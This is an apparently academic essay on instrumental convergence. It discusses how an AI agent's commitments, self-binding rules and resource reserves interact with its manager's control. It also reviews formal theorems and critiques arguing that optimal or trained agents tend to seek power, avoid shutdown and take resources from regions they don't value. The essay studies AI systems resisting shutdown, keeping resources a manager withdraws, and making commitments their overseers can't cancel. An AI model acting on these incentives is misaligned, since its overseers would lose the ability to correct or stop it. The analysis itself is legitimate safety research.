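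An agent that never reconsidered would do badly too, since it made its plans without knowing what would happen. Bratman and colleagues therefore give the agent a filter that discards options incompatible with its plans, and an override that brings some of them back for consideration. If the override is too sensitive, the agent spends time on options it then rejects, and if it isn't sensitive enough, the agent misses options it would have preferred to its plan. For the alloy agent, a message from the manager that the November review has been cancelled should trigger the override, but a mildly interesting result from alloy 212 shouldn't.

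Bratman and colleagues left open exactly what should trigger reconsideration. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, proposes that an agent should reconsider when an option incompatible with its plan looks valuable enough in some respect that the agent can check with almost no effort. The manager's "priority" label on an alloy would be a suitable signal, because reading it takes no real thought. The check will sometimes be wrong, because if it could predict perfectly what deliberation would conclude, the agent wouldn't need to deliberate.

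Cariani also points out that if deliberation used no resources, an agent could start from scratch every time. This reason for binding therefore weakens as thinking takes fewer resources relative to what is at stake. Cariani doubts it will disappear, because open-ended work such as finishing a half-written script has too many possibilities for brute computation to handle.

An intention of this kind binds an agent fairly weakly. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's later essays, someone who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up. But the same person judges whether the reason is good enough. This is a serious problem for an agent that expects its later self to judge badly, though not for one that only wants to save effort.

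### Owing something to somebody else

Promises to others are harder to drop. In Telang and colleagues' scheme, a *maintenance commitment* binds one agent, the debtor, to another, the creditor. If an initial condition holds, the debtor will keep a second condition true until a discharge condition is met. For example, a gardener might promise to keep a lawn green for as long as the owner pays. If the lawn turns brown in a dry week and the gardener restores it, the gardener has still kept the promise, although the brown spell would have broken a contract that required the lawn to be green at every moment.

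An agent can use such a promise to get resources. Suppose another department has spare machines and an untidy database. With the manager's permission, the alloy agent offers to keep the database free of errors until December if the department reserves some machine time for the agent. Telang and colleagues call this move "entice" in their 2014 paper. Once the department has accepted and the arrangement is running, the agent can suspend its goal of finding machine time. It resumes the goal if the department breaks the agreement.

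The agent can withdraw the offer freely until the other side has done its part. After that, cancelling breaks the agent's promise unless the creditor releases it. If the manager then cancels the alloy project in October, the notes and the floor rule can be dropped the same day, but the department still expects a clean database. The agent now has a reason from outside the project to keep working, and a creditor who may complain if it stops.

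Suppliers often offer a discount to customers who commit in advance. Suppose a cloud provider charges $1 per hour on demand, but $0.60 per hour to a customer who agrees to pay for 1,000 hours whether or not it uses them. The agent estimates an 80% chance that it will need all 1,000 hours and a 20% chance that it will need none. Buying on demand would cost $800 on average and the contract costs $600, so signing saves the agent $200 on average. This holds even if its later self would be neither foolish nor tempted, because the provider lowers the price only for customers who give up the freedom to leave.

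The provider must also believe the promise. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä asks how future AI systems could convince one another that they will keep their promises when no higher authority enforces agreements. They might inspect each other's code, but systems built like today's are probably too opaque for that, and an agent could secretly arrange something in the outside world before being inspected. They might jointly build a much more capable system to judge whether a promise is sincere, though this would take a lot of resources. Or they might rely on chains of trust, in which A trusts C because both trust B.

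Leskelä is doubtful about all three. Success would also have a drawback, because an agent that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. Present-day agents can avoid much of the difficulty by having their principals sign for them, which also keeps a person involved in each contract.

An agent that deals with many suppliers might prefer to make all its promises credible at once. Agents usually have reason to keep their goals as they are, but *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) mentions that an agent may want to change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to make deals with it. The review gives this as an example and doesn't model it. The idea seems sound as long as other parties can see the change. If they can't, the agent would be bound to its promises without getting better terms for them.

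Such a change would affect much more than a single contract. The agent would now value keeping promises for its own sake, so it would honour bargains that no longer served any of its original goals. Somebody could exploit it with a cleverly worded agreement. If a manager ordered it to break a contract, the order would conflict with one of its final goals, whereas an agent that valued contracts only for the supplies they bring could accept the loss and comply.

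Binding can also give people more control. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a robot that can do task A or task B for a person who has two buttons. If the robot commits itself to do A when the person presses button 1 and B when they press button 2, it has only one action available after each press, and the person can be sure of getting the task they choose. Without that commitment, the robot could do either task after either press, and the person would have to guess what it was planning.

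### A later self with different preferences

Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The economist Robert Strotz analysed this kind of self-binding in the 1950s, and the philosopher Jon Elster later made Ulysses its standard illustration. Economists call preferences *time-inconsistent* if an agent's ranking of two options changes merely because the options get closer. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly describe somebody who decides in the morning to cook lasagne but wants take-out instead when they walk past a take-out restaurant in the evening.

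A constant discount factor never causes this reversal. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 120 that arrives one step after a reward of 100 is worth 8% more than the earlier reward (0.9 × 120 = 108), whether the pair is a day or a year away. The reversal happens when an agent gives extra weight to whatever is available immediately.

Suppose an agent counts any later reward, however distant, at half its value. It reaches four points in turn and can stop at any of them, for a reward of 1.1, 2.1, 4 or 7.9 respectively. At the third point it would stop, because a later 7.9 counts as only 3.95. At the second it foresees this, so it compares 2.1 now with a later 4, which counts as 2, and would stop there too. At the first it therefore compares 1.1 with a later 2.1, which counts as 1.05, and stops. It gets 1.1 when 7.9 was available, even though it predicted its later choices correctly.

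Removing the option to stop at the third point solves the problem. From each of the first two points, the agent now looks ahead to 7.9, which counts as 3.95 and is better than stopping. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) analyses chains like this one. Deleting a single option can restore the best path, and so can a tiny increase in the last reward, which the agent would be willing to give up a lot to get. In the example, raising 7.9 to 8.1 would be enough.

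An AI system need not have this weakness, and one with a constant discount factor won't. But an agent's later self may want different things for other reasons. The alloy agent's October session may run on an updated model, follow revised instructions, or be drawn to one alloy after spending hours reading about it.

Suppose a reserve will be worth 100 in November, but an unbound later self has a 40% chance of spending it earlier on something worth 20. Setting up a rule that prevents this uses resources worth 5. Without the rule, the reserve is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 on average. With the rule, the agent gets 100 − 5 = 95, or 27 more. Spending the reserve early loses 100 − 20 = 80, so the rule is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 5/80, or 6.25%.

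If the later self is certain to choose as the present one would, binding prevents no loss and only gives up 5. A fully consistent agent that faces no other parties therefore gains nothing from binding itself, unless the rule saves deliberation. This makes self-binding hard to add to Omohundro's list of drives, because on his account capable agents remove inconsistencies from their preferences. The closer an agent comes to full consistency, the less it needs to guard against its later self, and the more its reasons for binding depend on its dealings with others.

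A lack of information doesn't justify binding either. If the October session would keep the reserve once it knew about the November requests, the January session only has to leave a note about them. A rule is useful if the October session would read the note, understand it and spend the hours anyway. But such a session might ignore the rule too, because it is only another line in the same notes.

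Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, saw the same difficulty in people. In *Long-Range Plans*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, he observes that a change of mind can end any long project. He suggests that when small tricks such as rewards stop working, we may need changes that "won't let us change ourselves back again". For the alloy agent, the simplest change of this kind would be to return 1,500 hours to the manager and ask for them back in November. The October session then couldn't spend them, and the manager would have more control than before. The agent could also protect the hours from its later self by moving them to an account that only opens in November, but if the manager couldn't open the account either, the manager would lose access to them too.

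It is also unclear whether an agent trained by reward forms lasting intentions at all. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026) contrasts two views of long projects. On one view, a project is a series of immediate decisions that stay consistent because the rewards stay the same. On the other, the agent forms an intention about the distant future and doesn't re-evaluate it at each choice. The paper argues that reinforcement learning models of human choice can't properly explain how a person who must do something unpleasant by Friday, and could put it off each day, manages to do it early.

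This claim is about human psychology, and the reinforcement-learning side can reasonably reply that a person who notices the growing risk of delay has an ordinary reason to act early. But if the paper is right, an artificial agent that decides only what to do next will have no lasting intentions unless something outside those decisions preserves them. A line in a notes file may then serve the same purpose as a person's memory of an intention.

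### Copies that work side by side

Suppose two copies of the alloy agent run at the same time, rather than in successive sessions, and share a balance of 1,900 hours. Each wants to run a 400-hour simulation, checks the balance, calculates that 1,500 hours would remain, and goes ahead. The balance falls to 1,100 hours, even though the copies have identical goals and neither knowingly broke the rule. They would have done better with a rule that gave each copy 200 hours to spend and required it to request any more.

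A consistent agent still has this reason to bind itself, because each copy's best choice depends on what the other is about to do. Bratman similarly says in *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) that plans help people organise their lives socially as well as over time. In Holton and colleagues' example, someone who has decided to make lasagne can ask a housemate to buy the pasta across town. If the cook then changes their mind, the housemate has wasted the trip and may be less willing to help next time.

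Early commitments are more valuable when agents share resources. White and colleagues warn that an agent that delays planning may fail to reserve something important, and find that others have taken it by the time it notices the need. Their software agents therefore form contracts in advance for each other's services and for resources in the environment. An agent that can rely on such a contract doesn't need to hoard, but it may reserve more than it needs if there is no penalty for doing so.

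The arrangements also take work to maintain. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, argues that much of a group's work goes into setting up and sustaining its organisation, even when the task is simple. In groups of AI agents, this work can produce shared commitments and goals that no user assigned, including the goal of keeping the group going. If the two copies above agreed on a budget, appointed a third copy to enforce it and set aside hours for the enforcer, they would have a small standing institution that used resources meant for alloys. Sunehag recommends training agents to leave authority over such arrangements with their users, and notes that one agent directed by a person can avoid some of the overhead of independent coordination.

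### What a binding rule shuts out

The agent has to weigh these benefits against the options that a rule removes. The reserve example left out this loss because the later self could only do worse than the plan. Suppose there is also a chance q that something worth 180 turns up before November, and that an unbound later self would rightly spend the reserve on it. The rule would then block a gain of 80 with probability q, which reduces its net value from 27 to 27 − 80q. Binding is still worth 19 if q is 10%, but it loses 5 if q is 40%. The agent should leave its later self free if q is above about 34%.

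How much an agent should bind itself depends on why its later choices might differ from its present ones. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) draws this distinction for people. Those who know they will face temptation value ways to bind themselves, while those who know they face uncertainty will pay to keep their options open. People who recognise neither problem are unlikely to pay for commitment or flexibility. Offering both can therefore reveal which problem someone thinks they have. The same test could be informative for an AI agent. If an agent gives up resources to restrict its successors, it expects them to choose badly by its present standards, and a developer who has just corrected its goals might well want to know that.

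Research on people also suggests that commitment can make an agent less likely to notice alternatives. Holton and colleagues report that people tend to stick with a goal they have chosen even before they have invested anything in it. In one of their studies, the participants who were most committed to their goal were also the worst at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives, though they still noticed when their own goal lost value. An artificial agent could miss alternatives in the same way if it uses a filter that takes little compute, because the filter discards incompatible options before the agent examines them.

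An exception clause can recover much of the lost value. If somebody can tell a use worth 180 from one worth 20, the rule can allow the first and still prevent the second. But the later self is a poor judge of exceptions if the rule was made because its judgement might be bad, since it could decide that every tempting simulation qualified. The manager is a better choice for the alloy agent, although this adds some delay, and a manager who can waive the rule can also end it.

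Outside suppliers, though, prefer customers who can't cancel. The cloud provider offered 0.6 per hour because the customer couldn't leave. If the manager could cancel at any time without a fee, the provider would have little reason to charge less than 1. So an agent seeking the best terms for its project has an incentive to offer commitments that its manager can't undo.

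## Mathematical models of resources and open options

The arguments so far rely on phrases such as "useful for almost any goal", and much of the disagreement is about what those phrases mean. A mathematical model replaces them with definitions, so anyone can check which conclusions follow from which assumptions. Researchers have proved two main families of theorems about instrumental convergence, one that models resources directly and one that models the range of options an agent has open.

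### Taking resources from a region the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a world divided into regions. At each step, the agent chooses one action for every region and allocates resources from its pool to the regions. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it sends there, and each action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Resources the agent doesn't send out stay in the pool. The agent evaluates a plan by adding up the scores it gives to each region's final state, and it follows the feasible plan with the highest total.

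Suppose there are two regions, a workshop and a neighbour's roof. The agent wants to test as many alloys as possible in the workshop. It is *indifferent* to the roof, meaning it gives every state of the roof the same score. It could send a robot to the roof to fit solar panels and collect energy.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such a plan a *cheap lunch* if every step returns all the resources the agent put in and at least one step produces something new. Here the robot comes back with energy. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with the agent's plans for other regions if it uses only resources those plans leave spare. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems.

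1. If an optimal plan leaves room for a compatible cheap lunch in a region the agent is indifferent to, then at least one optimal plan produces resources there.
2. If the resources from a compatible cheap lunch would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan produces resources in that region.
3. The second result still holds if the agent cares about the region to some extent, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the difference between the scores of the region's best and worst states.

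The first claim holds because an optimal plan that leaves the roof alone is still optimal after the solar panels are added. The panels make nothing in the workshop worse and can't change the roof's score. For the second, suppose the agent can test at most 50 alloys without energy from the roof and 70 with it. Any plan that leaves the roof alone scores at most 50 in the workshop, so it can't be optimal when another plan scores 70.

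For the third, suppose the agent does care about the roof, but the worst roof scores 15 less than the best. Taking the energy gains 20 and loses at most 15, so the agent still takes it. If the difference were 25, the theorem would no longer apply, but the agent might still fit the panels, because they might damage the roof only slightly.

A toy example, the Bit Universe, leads to a more extreme result. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and releases one unit of energy. It can use one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, though it may give some regions more weight than others.

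If the agent gives one region no weight, and the other regions contain at least as many 0s as that region has bits, then under every optimal plan the agent burns all of the region's bits or all but one. If the agent gives the region weight, it leaves at most one 0 there, because if two remained, it could burn one and use the energy to flip the other. People living in the region would probably want a particular pattern of 0s and 1s, which they would be unlikely to get in either case.

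Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer writers who expect powerful AI systems to leave people alone because there are plenty of resources elsewhere. In the model, the agent takes a region's resources if doing so is worthwhile, even when there are larger supplies elsewhere. They point out that a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. The agent trades with a region's inhabitants only while trade brings in more than force would.

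### What the regional model assumes

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an optimal plan produces some new resources in a region, which is weaker than their introductory claim that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". The agent does take nearly all the resources in their Bit Universe model, where it always has a use for another unit of energy.

The model also assumes away most of the drawbacks that made the informal argument controversial. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general principle that adding options never lowers the best result an agent can achieve, as long as its existing options stay available, keep their values and require nothing extra. Actual acquisition can take time, change the environment or provoke a response. In the regional model, these drawbacks would have to appear in the resources used or in the way a region changes. Showing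 that a real plan is a cheap lunch therefore requires answering most of the practical objections to it.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that the model takes the weight of each region as given. If designers gave the region where people live a high weight, the agent would move resources into it. He finds it unsurprising that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly, and compares this to how he treats coffee beans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could answer that a high weight doesn't help if the agent values the wrong things about the region, as with the pattern of bits. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on how hard human preferences are to specify, which the theorems don't address.

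The model covers how an agent acquires and saves resources, but not the lasting arrangements that would keep them available. In the model, unspent resources stay in the pool without upkeep, and no manager can withdraw them, so the agent has no reason to renew a login. The agent also chooses its whole plan at the start and never departs from it, so it has no reason to write rules for its later self.

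### Markov decision processes

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) starts from a standard model of decisions over time, the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action. A *reward function* gives every state a number, and a discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The state must therefore include anything that will matter later, such as the number of computing hours left.

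A *policy* tells the agent which action to take in each state. Its value from a given state is the expected sum of the discounted rewards that follow, and an *optimal* policy has the highest value possible. Turner and colleagues fix the states, actions and transitions, vary the reward function, and ask what the resulting optimal policies have in common.

Suppose an agent is in a hall with two doors that lock behind it. The first door leads to a landing with three rooms, and the second leads to a landing with one room. Once the agent enters a room, it stays there and receives that room's reward at every step. If it wants the highest average reward in the long run, it goes to the best of the four rooms, whichever landing leads there.

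There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four rooms, and each room is the best one in six of them. The first door is therefore optimal in 18 of the 24 assignments, and the second door in the other six. If all the assignments are equally likely, someone who doesn't know the agent's goal should expect it to take the first door with a probability of 75%.

The result depends on the agent's horizon. With a discount factor of zero, the agent cares only about the next step, so it compares the rewards of the two landings. Each door is then optimal for half of the possible reward assignments, regardless of the number of rooms.

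### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it in a state s, they average over a distribution D of reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V\* is the value of an optimal policy for R, starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the reward of its current state. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted sum into a kind of average reward per step, which stays bounded as γ approaches 1.

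In the example, suppose each room's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. On the second landing the agent can reach only one room, so its power is the average of one draw, 1/2. On the first landing it can choose the best of three rooms, so its power is the average of the highest of three draws, 3/4.

This equals the share of orderings that favour the first door only by coincidence. With six rooms behind the first door and two behind the second, that share would still be three quarters, but the power on the two landings would be 6/7 and 2/3. Power measures how well an agent can expect to do from a state, while the share measures how often moving to that state is the best choice.

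An action can lead to a less powerful state and still be optimal more often. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the second action is optimal twice as often. The first state keeps three final destinations open, and the second keeps two of those three. If the agent wants one of those two, going through the first state is a detour. Similarly, an agent that can already reach its goal may do better to go straight there than to collect more resources first.

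Power also depends on the chosen distribution D. If every reward function in D favoured the single room behind the second door, the second landing would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore need results that don't depend on one particular D.

### What "most reward functions" means

These results rely on rearranging rewards among states. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions produced by changing which states receive which rewards, without changing the rewards themselves. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with another action, if in every orbit it beats the other action for at least as many reward functions as it loses to it. Ties don't count for either action.

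This is weaker than it may sound, since it also allows equal numbers of wins and losses. Turner and colleagues compare it to a vote that the favoured action can't lose but may tie. They rule out a tie by showing that the favoured action also offers something extra that is worth having for some reward function. They also acknowledge that counting gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others.

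The first main result in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" is about keeping options open. Suppose two actions, A and B, lead to separate parts of the environment that the agent can't reach in any other way. Suppose also that the plans available after A contain a copy of those available after B, meaning that swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every plan that follows B into one that follows A. Then, for every discount factor, A is at least as likely as B to be optimal for most reward functions. If the agent also can't return to its starting point after B, A leads to at least as much power as B for most reward functions.

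The doors meet these conditions. Suppose we swap the names of the two landings, and swap the second door's only room with one of the three rooms behind the first door. The plan "go to the second landing and stay in its room" then becomes a plan that goes through the first door. The same swap turns any reward function that makes the second door strictly better into one that makes the first door strictly better. It never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so the first door must be strictly better at least as often as the second.

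The second main result is about agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Only the states that such an agent keeps visiting affect this average. If one set of possible long-run patterns contains a copy of another, and the patterns don't share states, then for most reward functions the agent does at least as well by ending up in the larger set. So for most reward functions, the agent won't settle permanently in any given state if it has others to choose from.

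Models often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. Turner and colleagues conclude that an agent in such a model will usually avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while surviving keeps thousands of outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring rule.

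The second result is about where the agent ends up, not how it gets there. A robot may pass through the middle of a room even if staying there forever is optimal for few reward functions. Both results assume an exactly optimal policy and a finite environment that the agent can fully observe.

### From open options to accumulated resources

Turner and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions, and that avoiding shutdown is often optimal too. They conjecture, but don't prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to seek power by accumulating resources, to the detriment of other agents.

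Part of this step is easy to prove. Suppose the alloy agent must choose permanently between an account with 2,000 hours of computing and one with 1,000. If the larger account lets it do everything the smaller one would, and more, the theorem about open options applies and the larger account is optimal for most reward functions. But this example assumes that the agent gives up nothing to get the extra hours.

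Accumulating resources usually takes time, may close off other options, and may lead a manager to intervene. A proof of the conjecture would have to show that the larger range of options remains despite these drawbacks. It would also have to model the other agents who lose out, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking would disempower others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* also points out that often no suitable measure of power will rank an agent's options.

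Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that agents take resources, but they assume that the resources are useful elsewhere and that taking them uses up little of what the agent already has. Neither family of theorems shows that the value of open options alone leads agents to accumulate resources.

Neither model includes standing obligations. The agent in these models is fully consistent, thinks without effort and doesn't need others to trust its promises, so it gains nothing by binding itself. If anything, an agent that prefers open options has a reason to avoid rules such as the alloy agent's floor of 1,500 hours, unless the rule prevents a larger loss of options later.

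### Agents that are not optimal

No real system follows an exactly optimal policy. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show that a decision-maker can tend to seek power without being optimal. They consider any procedure that makes a choice based on some setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if changing the setting can move its choice from the first set to the second.

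More exactly, suppose that for every setting that leads to an outcome in set A, there are n relabelled settings that lead to an outcome in set B, with no relabelled setting counted twice. Then in every orbit, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. In the two-door example, the second door's room can be swapped with any of the three rooms behind the first, so n is 3 and the ratio is three to one. The earlier theorem guaranteed only that the first door would be favoured in at least half of the comparisons, while this one guarantees three quarters.

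The result covers agents that maximise rewards and some that learn by trial and error. It also covers an agent that picks an outcome at random, because the larger set contains more of the outcomes. It doesn't cover an agent that makes the same choice whatever its setting.

Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a temple and collects items such as keys and swords. An older learning algorithm, DQN, never learns to leave the first room, whichever items are rewarded, so it isn't retargetable towards outcomes outside that room. An algorithm that explores better can find a sword elsewhere, so making swords more valuable than keys will lead it to leave the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that power-seeking tendencies will become stronger as a result. That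 would explain why weak agents show little sign of such tendencies, but the theorem doesn't establish that better training has these effects.

Predictions about an agent's behaviour also depend on whether one counts moves or later outcomes. The player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves. If rewards are attached to moves, an agent that picks the move with the highest reward will choose something other than "down" for at least four fifths of the relabellings. But suppose that every move except "down" kills the player. Someone counting moves would predict that the agent usually dies, while someone counting later outcomes would predict that it usually survives. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over final outcomes the more worrying kind and the more useful in practice.

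### Goals that training leaves open

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) counts only *training-compatible* goals, those consistent with what an agent did in training, because training doesn't choose goals at random. For example, researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where a coin was always at the far end. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both consistent with what it did in training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

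Krakovna and Kramar then consider the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. None of the states it can reach from there appeared in training, so swapping rewards among them does not affect how well a goal fits the training data. The counting argument therefore applies to these states.

In this model the agent receives the reward for shutdown once, but it can visit some other states repeatedly. Let n be the number of reachable states for which the discounted number of visits is more than one. Krakovna and Kramar prove that, leaving ties aside, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals. This lower bound is 75% when n is 3 and 99% when n is 99.

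The discount factor γ determines which states matter. If the agent reaches a state at step t and stays there, its discounted number of visits to that state is γ^(t − 1) / (1 − γ).

| Discount factor | Latest step at which the agent can arrive for the state to count |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 459 |

An agent with a longer horizon therefore has many more alternatives to shutdown that are worth waiting for. These alternatives have an advantage partly because the model gives reward for shutdown only once, while it can reward other states repeatedly. Developers could change this through the training reward, though the agent might not learn the reward they intended.

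Krakovna and Kramar state their other assumptions: the agent learns a goal, training selects that goal at random from the compatible ones, the environment is finite, rewards are never negative, and the new situation has no overlap with training. Random selection seems the least realistic of these. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the end, a simple rule that had worked before, rather than an arbitrary rule for unfamiliar levels. If training favours simple rules, then what an agent does when threatened with shutdown depends on which simple rule it has learned, and we can't find that out by counting all the compatible goals. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, similarly observes that the result replaces the assumption of optimality with one about training, and that no experiment has tested it.

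### Shutdown or accumulation

Thorstad objects that these theorems are mostly about avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe requires agents to pursue enough power to disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already pursuing that much power, but not why it would start. He also points out that power in the formal sense only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

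The theorems apply to any permanent loss of options, and shutdown is the clearest example. Losing the computing account in October is a smaller loss of the same kind, because it rules out many plans for the rest of the year. The theorems are therefore relevant to whether an agent would want to keep its resources and why it might resist when a manager withdraws them.

Thorstad is right that nobody has proved the conjecture about accumulation, and this reply doesn't change that. Like Sharadin's objection to the informal argument, his objection is much stronger against the claim that agents will take everything than against the claim that they will try to keep what they have.

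### The Dreamland problem

Thorstad's next objection uses the counting method to reach the opposite conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside. The theorem about open options then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions.

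The same trick works on the two doors. If we divide the single room behind the second door into nine identical cubicles and count each as a separate state, there are twelve final states, only three of them behind the first door. The first door's share falls from three quarters to one quarter, although nothing important about the building has changed.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, developers can solve the shutdown problem by building one. If agents would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike, the number of states doesn't predict what they will do, and the argument that they avoid shutdown also fails.

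A defender should accept the second half of the dilemma and count only differences that could matter to an agent's goal. An agent that wants corrosion data has no reason to prefer one flock of imaginary sheep to another, so Dreamland counts as one outcome, as shutdown did. In part of their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli similarly assign rewards to the items a player collects rather than to every possible screen.

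This reply works, but it concedes a lot, because the argument now requires a judgment about which differences matter to trained agents. That judgment depends on the agents as well as their environment. For goals that concern the outside world, shutdown probably still removes more options than it creates. But a figure such as three quarters is meaningless unless someone justifies the list of outcomes used to calculate it.

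### Relabelled goals and actual agents

Thorstad also argues that relabelling an agent's goal doesn't show how that agent will act. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most relabelled versions of its goal would have it continue.

The theorems could still be informative if the agent might easily have ended up with one of the other goals. Thorstad doubts this. He imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help, rob, blackmail or murder, and gives these outcomes the values 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four values, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value, the same count as for the four rooms. But Thorstad didn't acquire his values at random, so the count doesn't mean that he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. He expects that a capable AI system won't acquire its values at random through training either.

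Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They write that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking if we know nothing else about it, but add that we usually do know more, because designers try to specify good reward functions. Defenders can also point to Krakovna and Kramar, whose result covers the part of a goal that training leaves undetermined. This helps their case if a new situation is so unfamiliar that training gives no guidance, but it helps less with language models, because their training covers so much human writing about what is acceptable.

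The counting argument therefore fails as a forecast of what a particular system will do. It is more useful as a warning to developers. If shutdown is the best outcome for only a small share of possible goals, developers who want an agent to accept it can't assume that it will by default. They must give the agent a goal or a constraint that has this effect.

A better reply may be to use an argument that doesn't count goals. Clark considers a single agent with a fixed goal that takes time to achieve. Any risk that the manager will cancel the project lowers the progress the agent can expect, so the agent has reason to give something up to remove that risk. The argument is the same whether the goal concerns alloys, paperclips or whales, and it doesn't involve relabelling goals.

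The argument requires the agent to treat its goal as settled and see nothing useful in the manager's decision. An agent that thought the manager might have a good reason to cancel, perhaps because the early results were wrong, would see some value in leaving that decision open. Clark accepts that people disagree about how often AI systems treat their goals as settled. The argument also gives only the direction of the incentive. Whether the agent acts on it depends on whether it can find an easy enough way to reduce the risk, and on what else it cares about.

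## Decision-tree models of an agent whose goals are unknown

The Markov theorems assume that an agent adds up discounted rewards from the states it passes through. A *decision tree* doesn't need that assumption. It has points where the agent chooses, points where chance determines what happens next, and final outcomes, which the agent may value in any way. The philosophers J. Dmitri Gallow and Christian Tarsney have used such trees to study what instrumental rationality alone makes an agent likely to do, and they reach rather different conclusions about resources.

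### Drawing goals at random

Like Thorstad, Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent won't necessarily pursue everything that would help it. So to predict what it will do, we have to look at particular decisions, including their drawbacks and alternatives.

Gallow starts with a decision, specified by the available acts and the probability of each outcome after each act. He then assigns every outcome a random value. The values are independent, and each is distributed symmetrically around the same average. Gallow assumes that the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, and calculates how likely the agent is to choose each act. If there are n acts, an act is convergent in a weak sense when the agent chooses it with probability greater than 1/n.

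This standard is easy to meet. Gallow compares it to asking people for a number between one and a billion. People like round numbers, so they are more likely to answer 500,000,000 than 456,034, but 500,000,000 is still a very unlikely answer.

In most of Gallow's results, an outcome includes the act that led to it. An agent that loves calculating digits of pi may dislike interrupting the calculation to seize more computers, and the model should allow for that.

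### Leaving less to chance

If an agent has only two acts to choose from, random goals make neither more likely, because for every set of values that favours one act there is an equally likely set that favours the other.

With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be best. Suppose act A leads to one outcome for certain, while B and C each have an even chance of leading to either of two outcomes. All five outcomes are different, and their values come from the same normal distribution (a bell curve). The expected utilities of B and C are each an average of two random values, so they tend to be closer to the middle than A's. A is therefore more often very good and more often very bad. These effects would cancel out if A were compared with only one other act. With two others to beat, very good values raise A's chance of being best by more than very bad values lower it. A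 is the best act about 36.6% of the time, and B and C about 31.7% each.

The spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared outcome probabilities. This square root is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and about 0.71 for an act with two equally likely outcomes. Gallow proves that, other things being equal, an act with a higher value is more likely to be best. The bias toward such acts is limited, because each of n acts is best with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts.

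Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance. Self-improvement may well leave more to chance, since an agent can't foresee what it will choose once it reasons better.

### Keeping desires and keeping choices

Suppose an agent will later choose between a and b. It can keep its present desires until then, or replace them with desires that will certainly lead it to choose a. If it cares only about getting a or b, it never loses by keeping its desires, and it gains if it prefers b.

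The agent may also care about whether its desires have changed. If it does, keeping them lets it choose the better of two outcomes, while changing them leads to only one. If the values of these three outcomes come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the agent keeps its desires two thirds of the time. Gallow expects the same mechanism to work in many other decision trees, though not all.

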